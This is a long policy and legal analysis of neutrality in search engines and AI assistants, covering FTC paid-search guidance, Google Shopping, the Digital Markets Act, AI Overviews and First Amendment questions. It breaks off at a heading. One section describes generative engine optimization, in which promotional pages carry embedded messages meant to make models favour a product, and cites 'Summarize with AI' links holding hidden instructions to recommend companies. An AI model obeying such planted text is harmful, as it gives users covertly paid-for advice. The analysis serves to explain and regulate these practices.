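Search engines had traditionally ranked pages by relevance, so the staff thought people could reasonably expect an impartial order. A search engine that doesn't label paid results takes advantage of that expectation. The FTC had already acted on the same principle against infomercials presented as independent television programmes. The staff also cited a survey in which 60% of American internet users had never heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. Once told, 80% said disclosure was important.

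The staff wanted a clear label on every paid placement. They were less strict about paid inclusion, which they thought could help users by bringing more pages into the index. Search engines still had to explain paid inclusion, and to disclose it prominently if it distorted the ranking. Eleven of the twelve search sites the staff examined already separated paid results from the rest. Some used labels such as "Sponsored Links", while others used vague ones such as "Spotlight" or none at all. The staff recommended no formal action but asked all search companies to review their sites.

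FTC staff wrote to search engines again in June 2013 because paid results had become harder to recognize. According to the FTC, the letters went to seven general search engines and 17 that specialized in shopping, travel or local business. Staff asked for labels and visual cues that people would notice and understand, and said the same principle applied to any future form of search, such as voice assistants. In a cover letter to the specialized sites, Engle (2013), an FTC official, said they could instead make clear when results were "based at least in part on payment by a third party".

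Under this guidance, a search engine may rank pages in any order if it discloses when payment affects the results. Grimmelmann rejected search neutrality but accepted this requirement.

### When one text is both answer and advertisement

The FTC's letters work best when a page consists of separate items, each either paid for or not. An assistant can preserve that separation by putting ads in a box outside its answer. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label the ads, keep them apart from the answers and not let them influence what the assistant says. Anthropic said the next month that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

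Payment can also affect the answer itself. Suppose someone asks an assistant for an office chair good for the back. If a chair company buys a sentence in the reply, the developer can label that sentence. But if the company pays to add its page to those the assistant reads, there may be no single sentence to label. The answer might describe three chairs accurately and include one that would otherwise have been missing. This resembles paid inclusion, and Engle's wording covers it well because the whole answer depends partly on payment. The developer should therefore label the whole answer and name the company that paid.

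One way to decide whether a label is necessary is to test whether the answer would have been the same without the payment. A developer can run the question many times both with and without the paid material and compare the replies. Outsiders can only approximate this, for instance by comparing accounts that see ads with accounts that don't, which may run on different models. So OpenAI can check its promise about ads much more easily than its users can.

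The FTC wrote to the search companies that advertisers paid, but a chair company can now influence an AI assistant's answer without paying the developer. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the business of generative engine optimization, which tries to get clients' products into the answers of AI search tools. The optimizer writes many versions of a promotional text, each worded like a question people might ask, so that the tool's search is likely to find one. Each version also contains a message meant to make the model favour the product after reading the page. The optimizer posts these texts on the client's site and on sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit. It then repeatedly asks the assistants the same questions and adjusts the texts.

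An AI assistant's answer can look less commercial than a page of search results. In one comparison by Wen and colleagues, a Google search for moisturizing skincare products brought up mostly labelled advertisements and premium brands, while a language model discussed ingredients and picked different products. Readers who distrust sponsored links may not think to question an answer like that. The paper also cites a Microsoft report on "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies.

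It is less clear how well such methods work. Of the five academic studies that Wen and colleagues compare, four ran on fixed collections of text and one queried live services, but only about websites in a restricted domain. All five assumed that the assistant would find the promotional text, which a real optimizer can't count on. Optimization companies do measure their results on live systems, but they publish few details and have a service to sell.

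Developers can't disclose payments they don't know about, but they can show which sources an answer used. Wen and colleagues also want outside auditors to test how strongly commercial material affects the answers. The company that pays for disguised promotion is probably a better target for the law than the developer, and the FTC already has guides on endorsements and testimonials.

Political money is harder to regulate because American law protects political speech much more strongly than advertising. A landlords' association that pays an optimizer to spread pages against rent control is trying to win an argument rather than sell a chair, but a tenant would have as much reason as a chair buyer to want to know about the payment.

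### The FTC's search-bias inquiry

The FTC also investigated self-preferencing, or giving one's own services better placement than rivals'. Specialized search sites accused Google of putting its own shopping and local results in prominent boxes, and of changing its algorithms to push competing sites down. The FTC's staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, interviewed Google executives and studied how changes to the results page had affected clicks.

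The commissioners wanted to know whether Google had made the changes mainly to exclude competitors or to improve its product. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) concludes that the main reason was to improve the product, and the commissioners closed this part of the inquiry. Google had tested how its own content affected users and moved that content down when it made results worse. Click data suggested that users had benefited, and other search engines had made similar changes.

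The commissioners acknowledged that rivals had been hurt. Google had cut comparison sites like Foundem to one or two on the first page of shopping results, and the sites it removed lost a great deal of traffic. But the FTC counted the change in Google's favour as greater diversity, because it made room for shops and other websites.

The commissioners wrote that "reasonable minds may differ" about how to design a results page, and they did not want to second-guess a design that had plausible reasons and ample evidence behind it. Their caution makes sense for a single change to a page, but it is less reassuring as a general rule, because a company that tests everything can usually find some evidence that users liked what it did.

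### Google Shopping

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, examined very similar conduct and reached the opposite result, fining Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. According to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), Google placed its own comparison-shopping service at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the ordinary algorithms that demoted competing services. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page.

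The practice began in Germany and Britain in January 2008. After the demotions, traffic to some rivals fell suddenly by 85% in Britain and by as much as 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's own service in Britain grew 45-fold. The European Commission had an internal document from 2006 in which Google admitted that its first shopping service, Froogle, "simply doesn't work", which made it harder to attribute the later growth to a better product.

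The Commission ordered Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display its own service and competing ones, but left Google to work out how. The remedy didn't require Google to put any particular site first, and Google could keep a useful shopping box if rivals could compete for places in it on equal terms. This partly answers the FTC's worry about condemning improvements, because people may like a box and still lose something when only one company can appear in it.

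Google appealed twice, and the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) summarizes the results. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but found no proof that Google had harmed competition in general search, as opposed to comparison shopping. In September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal. It also said that a dominant company doesn't automatically break the law by treating its own services better than its rivals'.

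The judgment by the Court of Justice of the EU (2024) therefore relies on the circumstances. Google had combined two practices, promoting its own results and demoting its rivals', and three facts about the market made the combination an abuse:

- Comparison sites needed traffic from Google. More visitors brought them more merchants, which made them more useful, so losing visitors could start a decline that ended in closure.
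- Users mostly looked at the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible ones were the most relevant.
- Rivals could not effectively replace the lost traffic through apps, advertisements or other search engines.

The second fact probably applies even more strongly to AI assistants, because a person who gets one recommendation has no second result to look at. The other two depend on the market. If a developer has a small share of users, a booking site that its assistant ignores can still reach customers through other assistants and search engines, so the same favouritism might be lawful. This makes sense in competition law, but bad advice harms the user who receives it just as much when the assistant is unpopular.

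### The Digital Markets Act

The Google Shopping case ended more than sixteen years after the conduct began. The EU's Digital Markets Act was meant to be quicker because it sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others, so the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse in each market. The article also requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking, the closest that EU competition rules come to general search neutrality.

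Alphabet, Google's parent company, had to comply from March 7, 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that it had not. The decision covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Google must stop favouring them and explain how it will comply, or face periodic penalties. Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) reports that the fine for search was €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports a total fine of €890 million, which also covered Google's app store.

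So the Act saved time, but the Commission still took 28 months, during which Google changed its results page a great deal. Rijo notes that the finding doesn't cover AI Overviews.

The ban could still apply to them. The Act defines ranking broadly enough to cover a service that presents only one result, by whatever technical means. If an AI Overview recommended Google's flight search and left out equally good rivals, Google would have trouble arguing that this wasn't ranking. It is less certain that the ban would cover the same recommendation in a separate assistant app. When the European Commission designated Alphabet as a gatekeeper in 2023, it listed eight services, including Google Search and the Chrome browser but not an assistant.

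### How to find self-preferencing in a paragraph

For the Google Shopping decision, the Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and could measure each service's position directly. It also used experiments to separate the effect of position from that of quality, and found that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. An investigator studying an AI assistant would need different measurements.

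| On a results page | In a written answer |
|---|---|
| The service's position | Whether the answer names the service, and how early |
| Pictures and boxes that only the company's service gets | A fuller description, warmer wording or a link that only the company's service gets |
| Algorithms that demote only rivals | Rivals that the assistant found in its search but left out |
| Clicks that move to the company's service | What people choose after reading the answer |

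Google's assistant might recommend Google's flight search because it is the best one, so counting recommendations isn't enough to show favoritism. A tester could write descriptions of two flight services, give them to the assistant as search results, and swap the names in half of the trials. If the assistant recommends the service with Google's name in 70% of a thousand trials, it must be responding to the name, because each name appeared with each description equally often.

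That still doesn't show that Google arranged it. A model may favour a famous name because its training text does. The tester should run the same trials on assistants from other companies. If they also choose Google's name about 70% of the time, fame is the likely cause, but if they choose it half the time, Google should explain the difference. The Raffs compared search engines in a similar way. The test on assistants is better because the tester controls the descriptions, whereas the Raffs had to accept whatever information each search engine had about their site.

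Swapping names won't catch everything. A developer could make its assistant search the developer's services first, so that rivals' pages never reach the model. An investigator would need the company's records to see this, as the Commission did. The equal-treatment remedy would be fairly easy to apply here, since the developer could put its own services through the same search as everyone else's. It would be harder to apply to preferences the model picked up in training, because there may be no separate rule to remove.

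### Publishers and AI Overviews

The second part of the FTC's 2013 inquiry, which has become more relevant than the first, concerned some sites' complaints that Google had copied their content, passed it off as its own, and threatened to remove them from search entirely when they objected. Three of the commissioners were strongly concerned that rivals might stop investing in new content if Google could take it. Google promised to stop these practices. *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) notes that the commitments ran for five years. They had therefore lapsed well before Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024.

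Publishers now make a similar complaint about AI Overviews, because newspapers depend too heavily on search to leave it just to keep their reporting out of the overviews. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI services on unfair terms. Google has since offered publishers a way to opt out, and the Commission sent them a questionnaire about it in the summer of 2026, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

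*Google AI summaries* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that French daily newspapers had complained to France's competition authority. By the end of October, five French publishers' groups had also sent the European Commission evidence from the July 22 launch of AI Overviews in France, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Fines in the EU case can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

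Turkey has moved fastest. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an interim order of October 8, 2026 requires Google to let news sites leave its AI answers and stay in ordinary search. The order also covers non-discrimination and the value of the publishers' content. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries* reported the full investigation on November 2.

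Brazil and Japan have their own inquiries. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google give publishers more control over the use of their content in AI Overviews. It also proposed that Google rank results fairly, including in its AI features, and give businesses an effective way to raise problems, which Foundem could have used in 2006.

A right to opt out gives publishers some bargaining power, but it could make the answers worse. If newspapers withdraw their reporting on rent control, an AI Overview has to rely more on the remaining sites. Advocacy groups and companies with something to sell will probably stay, since they want assistants to repeat what they publish. A rule that is fair to publishers could therefore bias the selection of sources, which is one reason to prefer terms that persuade newspapers to stay, such as payment.

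### The US remedies and "assistant neutrality"

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The court issued its decision on remedies on September 2, 2025. As Anita Srinivasan describes them in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the remedies restrict exclusive contracts that make Google's search engine, browser or assistants the default, and require Google to share certain data and search results with rivals. They don't cover how an assistant writes an answer or shows its sources.

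Srinivasan wants to fill this gap with "assistant neutrality", which covers two points at which a company can influence what people see: which assistant opens when somebody presses a button or says a wake word, and how that assistant builds its answer. Srinivasan proposes four obligations.

- Device makers could still choose a default assistant, but no contract could make it exclusive, and users could change it with a simple setting.
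- Assistants would disclose what an answer relied on, with links to specific sources where feasible.
- Rival assistants could get access to search indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory commercial terms.
- Independent overseers would publish a few figures, such as how many contracts are non-exclusive and how often answers name their sources.

The EU has already imposed measures that correspond roughly to the first and third obligations. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to competing AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026).

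The proposal would bring less neutrality than its name suggests. The first and third obligations give people more assistants to choose from, which helps someone who already suspects that an answer is slanted. Only the second concerns the answer itself, and an assistant could satisfy it with links to four good studies against rent control and none in favour. The published figures could even encourage token links, because they would measure whether an answer names its sources, not whether it represents them fairly. Still, Srinivasan deliberately avoids telling companies how to rank or design anything, so the proposal largely avoids the FTC's objection to second-guessing product design.

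In *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews*, Singh, a competition lawyer at Yale, goes much further, arguing that Google is using its search monopoly to take over the market for AI answers. Singh says publishers can't refuse to supply the content for these answers, which Google puts in the best place on the page. Singh's two legal theories are monopolization and tying, which means making customers who want one product take another with it.

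Google's likely defence to the first is that AI Overviews improve search. The FTC accepted a similar argument in 2013, but Singh points out that a court rejected one from Microsoft, which had built its web browser into Windows, so a monopolist's design choices aren't automatically lawful. A court would have to ask whether Google could give users the same benefit with less harm, for example by offering publishers a real opt-out.

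The tying claim looks weaker. Some American courts require proof that the seller forced the second product on customers, and Google can reply that people are free to scroll past the summary. Singh answers that few people do, so prominent placement has much the same effect as force. This is reasonable as a point about behaviour, but Singh admits that tying claims failed against both Microsoft and Apple. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg have sued Google over its use of AI in search rather than wait for regulators.

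There is also a case for leaving the market alone, because if AI assistants are fast replacing search engines, as Singh writes, Google's old monopoly may matter less each year even without court action. But Singh also notes that Microsoft faced the same kind of threat from the web and used Windows to fight it. A company in that position has a strong motive to favour its own new product before rivals become established. An investigation could do the most good at that stage, but regulators then have the least evidence that anyone has been harmed.

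## May a government require balance or accuracy?

In the United States, the answer depends mostly on whether the government is running its own service or telling a private company how to run one. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to other people's speech, but the government may pick a side in its own speech, which lawyers call government speech. A city can publish a leaflet in favour of rent control without printing another against it, but it can't fine a newspaper for covering only one side.

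The government can deal with an AI assistant as a customer or as a regulator. A federal agency that buys an assistant for its staff is a customer and can ask for what it wants. If the agency tells the developer how the public version must discuss race or rent, it is acting as a regulator. Public libraries are harder to classify because a county owns the library but other people wrote the books in it.

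### Removing books from a public library

In 1976 a school board on Long Island, New York, removed several books from its school libraries, including *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. The board called the books anti-American and "just plain filthy", and overrode the committee it had appointed to review them. Students sued, and in *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982) the Supreme Court let their case go ahead by five votes to four.

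The justices in the majority didn't agree on a rule. Justice William Brennan thought the case depended on the board's motive. In his view, a board could remove a book for being vulgar or unsuitable for teaching, but not because its members disliked the ideas in it. This test is close to Asheim's distinction between a selector and a censor, and it has the same weakness, since motives are hard to prove. He applied it only to removals, not to purchases. Justice Byron White, who cast the fifth vote, wanted a trial on the board's reasons before he addressed the constitutional question.

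Brennan imagined a Democratic school board that removed every book by or in favour of Republicans. Even Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, agreed that this would be unconstitutional, though he thought such extreme cases rarely come up.

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), six justices upheld a law requiring libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filters against pornography. The ALA had objected that the filters also blocked lawful pages. Rehnquist, writing the lead opinion for four of the six, reasoned that librarians have always had to decide what is worth having, and that courts shouldn't make them defend each choice as if it were censorship. The other two gave weight to adults' ability to ask a librarian to unblock a page. In dissent, Justice David Souter compared filtering to buying an encyclopedia and then cutting out pages. His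 comparison also fits the filter that kept a library's AI tool from returning anything on the Tulsa massacre, since the library had already paid for a tool that could search the subject.

The most important recent case began in 2021, when Llano County in central Texas took 17 books off its public library shelves after residents complained. The books included a history of the Ku Klux Klan for teenagers, picture books about farting, and Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*. Seven library users sued, and a trial judge ordered the county to put the books back. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that order by ten votes to seven.

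Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan gave two reasons in the lead opinion. He read the right to receive information as a right to stop the government from blocking a willing supplier, not a right to make the government supply a book. Nobody can sue a library for failing to buy *Caste*, and Duncan saw no good reason to treat removing it differently. Anyone who wanted the book could buy it or borrow it from a friend.

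The second reason was government speech. A person who compiles an anthology of other people's poems expresses a view about which poems are good. In Duncan's account, a library building a collection likewise expresses the view that its books are worth reading. Because the county is the speaker, the Free Speech Clause doesn't stop it from changing that view.

Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the dissenters, would have kept Brennan's rule that officials may not remove books to suppress ideas they dislike. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had also rejected the government-speech argument in a 2024 case about school libraries in Iowa. A good library may hold both Marx and *Mein Kampf*. The judges wrote that if the state were speaking through all the library's books, it would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", a phrase they borrowed from the Supreme Court.

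Duncan can answer that the county endorses the books only as worth reading, not as right. That makes the message coherent, but it weakens the usual justification for letting a government choose by viewpoint, which is that voters can punish officials for what they say. Voters are much less likely to object to a missing book than to a leaflet they have read, because the shelf doesn't show that the book was ever there.

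On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the library users' appeal. The refusal doesn't mean that the justices agree with the Fifth Circuit, whose ruling remains in force only in its three states.

The government-speech argument is easier to accept for an AI assistant that a city runs under its own name. If the city's housing chatbot writes that the rent ordinance has kept tenants in their homes, the city is making that statement, which has no other author. The city may therefore choose the chatbot's viewpoint more freely than it may choose library books in much of the country, and a tenant who wants the case against the ordinance will probably need another source.

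### The AI that a government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when someone asks for facts and must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. They must also be neutral, nonpartisan tools, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

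The order asks for neutrality of wording, but its examples of distortion come from one side. They include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Singling out these ideas in a regulation of private companies would raise constitutional problems. The government has more freedom as a customer. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that strongly oppose the government's wider AI policy, accept that the order may well be lawful as a rule for federal purchases.

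In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. The guidance relies mostly on paperwork. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts for language models and ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. They also need a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions or specifications, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's internal numbers where possible.

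Reviewing documents is a weak test of whether a model is neutral. An agency could receive a complete set and still not know whether the model describes rent control fairly, unless someone asked the model many questions. The advantage over a list of approved answers is that no official has to write down the correct view of a disputed question.

The government's freedom as a customer has a limit. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said in their other work. By the same reasoning, an agency may buy an assistant that stays out of politics, but it shouldn't be able to cancel the contract because the developer's public assistant discusses systemic racism.

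In practice, it is hard to keep a government's requirements for the AI it buys from affecting the AI everyone else uses. A developer can give a federal customer separate standing instructions at little cost, but training a separate model is expensive. If the slant the government objects to comes from training, the cheapest way to keep the contract may be to change the model for everyone.

### Search rankings as opinions

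Courts mostly sided with private companies when deciding whether the law could correct their rankings. Search King, an Oklahoma business, sold advertising on websites that Google rated highly. In 2002 Google sharply lowered Search King's own PageRank, the score Google gave pages for their importance, and Search King sued. A federal trial court ruled for Google in *Search King v. Google* (2003), even though it accepted that Google had lowered the score on purpose. The judge held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance that cannot be proved false.

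In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New Yorkers who had written about the Chinese democracy movement sued Baidu, China's leading search engine, alleging that it kept their work out of its results, even for users in the United States, to satisfy the Chinese government. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor, who may leave out articles for political reasons, and reasoned that a court can't promote democracy by forcing a company to publish democratic views.

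Both rulings came from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them. They also protect more conduct than Grimmelmann's advisor theory would, because he thought a search engine owed its users loyalty. Baidu would probably fail his test, because it allegedly knowingly hid pages about the democracy movement from people searching for them. But the people who sued were writers who wanted an audience. A user who had relied on a promise of complete results would have had a different complaint, and Furman's comparison with a newspaper wouldn't fully answer it.

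### Balance on private platforms

American law once required balance from some private companies. Under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission made radio and television stations cover important public issues and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. The Supreme Court upheld related rules in 1969, largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Commission abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

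In 2021, Texas barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and a Florida law gave similar protection to candidates and news organizations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that under the First Amendment, a platform produces its own expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed such as Facebook's and how to order them, just as a newspaper does with its content. She wrote that the government has no business deciding "the right balance of private expression".

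That sentence is the biggest legal obstacle to a law requiring AI assistants to be balanced. Arranging other people's posts seems less expressive than writing an answer, so if the Constitution protects the arrangement, it should protect the answer at least as much. But this argument works only if a person is doing the expressing. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform would still be making an expressive choice if its owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to determine what that meant.

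Duncan's reliance on *Moody* in *Llano* is also awkward. He took from it the idea that someone who selects other people's work is speaking, which Kagan had used to protect a private company from the government, and applied it to protect a government from its library users.

### Is a model's output speech?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the First Amendment mostly doesn't apply to what models write. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a model produces a paragraph, nobody with free-speech rights is communicating it. The model has no rights. Its developer built it to write about almost anything and usually doesn't know what it will tell a particular user. The user asked a question but didn't write the reply. Salib wants governments to be able to pass safety laws, such as laws against models that explain how to make weapons,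 without meeting the very strict tests for laws that restrict speech.

The most common reply is that people have a right to receive information even if its source has no rights of its own. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue this in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). A good precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The foreign publishers had no obvious claim under the US Constitution, but the Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the American addressees. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation rely on the same case. They add that users of an assistant are more than an audience, since they supply instructions and material and then ask for changes.

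Salib can point out that a person wrote every pamphlet in *Lamont*. I doubt that this matters much to the reader.

 A tenant who asks for the arguments against rent control has the same use for them whoever or whatever put them into words.

The listeners' argument has a limit, because readers also have an interest in not being misled. This is why American law lets the government act against deceptive advertising. A right to receive an answer is a much stronger objection to a law that bans the answer than to one that stops a company from lying about how it produced the answer.

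Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, although she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights.

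Salib's argument seems strongest for a single sentence that nobody chose, such as a wrong figure for the legal rent increase. It is weaker for a developer's general policy. OpenAI writes in its *Model Spec* that an assistant should usually not take a stance on moral questions. People made that decision, which is much like an editor's, and a law that reversed it would override their judgement.

### The FTC's theory of deception

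In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some slanted AI answers as consumer deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI. Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it, and the public had until July 31 to comment. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal on August 31.

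PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the three-part test for deception that the FTC has used since 1984. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must matter to the consumer's decisions. The FTC starts with the companies' marketing, such as xAI calling its assistant Grok "truth-seeking" and Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC argues that because of these claims, and because people buy such tools to solve problems, consumers expect the best answer the system can give. A company that secretly trains its system towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving them.

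The FTC's main example, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is a model that gives distorted answers to factual questions in order to correct what its developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, although a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they happen.

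Oddly, this focus on intention means the FTC would leave alone the accidental sentence, for which Salib's argument is strongest, and pursue the deliberate policy, which looks most like an editor's decision. The FTC could reply that it is regulating the advertisement, not the answer, and that misleading commercial claims have no First Amendment protection. That reply works if the company only has to stop calling the assistant objective, which is ordinary advertising law. But if the company has to change the answers, the government is deciding what the assistant should say.

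Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid the problem by making clear to users that it is prioritizing objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and neither would a notice that appears once and then disappears. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

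The FTC's earlier rule on paid search results was much easier to follow, because a company knows whether somebody paid it. It is harder to know whether an assistant has an ideological objective. A developer might tell its model to mention both displaced tenants and unbuilt flats in any answer on rent control. Some users would call this balance and others a political agenda. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

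### The clash with Colorado

The proposal is also meant to fulfill a December 2025 order from President Trump, which told the FTC to explain when its powers override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) said Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideology.

Colorado had already replaced the law by then. xAI challenged the original in court in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The replacement came in May and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses using the systems must notify the people affected. The new act also sets out how to divide fault between developers and these businesses when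 someone sues for discrimination under existing state law.

According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the law excludes AI that isn't intended for such decisions. It would cover a program that scores rental applicants for landlords, but probably not an assistant that answers a general question about rent control.

Suppose such a program predicts which applicants will miss a payment, and its developer adjusts the scores because they would lead landlords to reject far more people from one racial group. A landlord who bought the program as the most accurate predictor available could reasonably complain if nobody mentioned the adjustment. But the developer could avoid deceiving the landlord by disclosing it. The two laws would conflict only if Colorado required the developer to keep the adjustment secret, and the three groups say the FTC has identified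 no state law that requires a company to deceive anybody.

Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises companies on the FTC's proposal, notes that federal law can also displace a state law that obstructs its purpose. This gives the FTC a better argument than claiming a direct conflict. Fear of liability in Colorado might push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But a policy statement is a weak basis for claiming that federal law displaces Colorado's. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the cable company Comcast because the agency had tried to enforce principles from a policy statement without clear authority from Congress. The FTC's proposal has the same problem, which only Congress can fix.

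### Support for the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, welcomed the proposal as an important step. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the FTC to extend the proposal to foreign propaganda. State-controlled media publish a great deal and rarely charge for it, so AI systems find and cite them easily. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government, and to keep records of their major sources as evidence for the accuracy they advertise.

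The case for telling users is fairly strong, because few of them check the sources. FDD cites Pew research that found people click on the sources in a search engine's AI summary only 1% of the time. A note that an article comes from Russian state media is also factual, like the note that a housing study comes from a landlords' association. But FDD's request doesn't fit the FTC's theory very well, since the FTC is concerned with what developers do deliberately and most of them don't set out to spread propaganda. The labels would also work only for pages that an assistant looks up, because nobody can reliably trace a sentence to one newspaper among the billions of pages a model learned from.

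Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) give the FTC more limited support in *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. They agree that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech but disagree with the FTC's remedy, because they think it would replace many regulators with one who has the same power over what assistants say.

### No unaltered baseline

The most basic objection is that there is no accurate model for a developer to distort. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation base this argument on how models are trained. A model that has only learned from text is accurate, in the technical sense, when it predicts that text well, even if the text is wrong. Such a model is not much use, since it may not answer a question or stop when it should. In post-training, people make it useful by deciding which replies are better. The FTC therefore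 can't tell a developer to remove its judgements and go back to the plain facts, because no earlier stage of the model consisted of plain facts.

The objection is right about models as a whole. If a developer removed every instruction about political subjects, the assistant's account of rent control would still reflect the slant of its training text and the preferences of its raters, which is no more neutral than ranking pages by their number of links. But the objection proves less about particular facts. The groups accept that individual statements can be accurate or inaccurate, and an assistant that gives the wrong legal limit on a rent increase is wrong however it was trained.

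It also doesn't excuse a company that lies about its own choices. The groups agree that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. So the disagreement is about what the companies have promised. Inserra and colleagues point out that the FTC's earlier cases involved measurable claims, such as a promise of no hidden fees. "Truth-seeking" is much vaguer, like *The New York Times*'s motto "All the News That's Fit to Print", which nobody thinks the FTC should check.

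Vague marketing can still mislead consumers, but the FTC would need evidence of how they understand it. The three groups note that the FTC cites no survey on what users expect. It does cite a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking, which PPC Land traces to a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research. That figure suggests that a hidden slant could do harm, but it doesn't show that users believe the assistant has no slant. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the FTC doesn't call liberal answers deceptive in themselves, but treats every model as if it came with an implied promise not to lean liberal.

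Conservative and business-friendly groups objected too. A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026). Inserra and colleagues asked how the FTC would tell a political agenda from a mistake, and what would happen when a later commission decided different views were accurate.

That worry already applies today. The World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines don't cause autism. The three groups point out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says this conclusion is "not an evidence-based claim". An assistant that follows the WHO could be accurate and still disagree with the government judging its accuracy.

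### What a company could have to disclose

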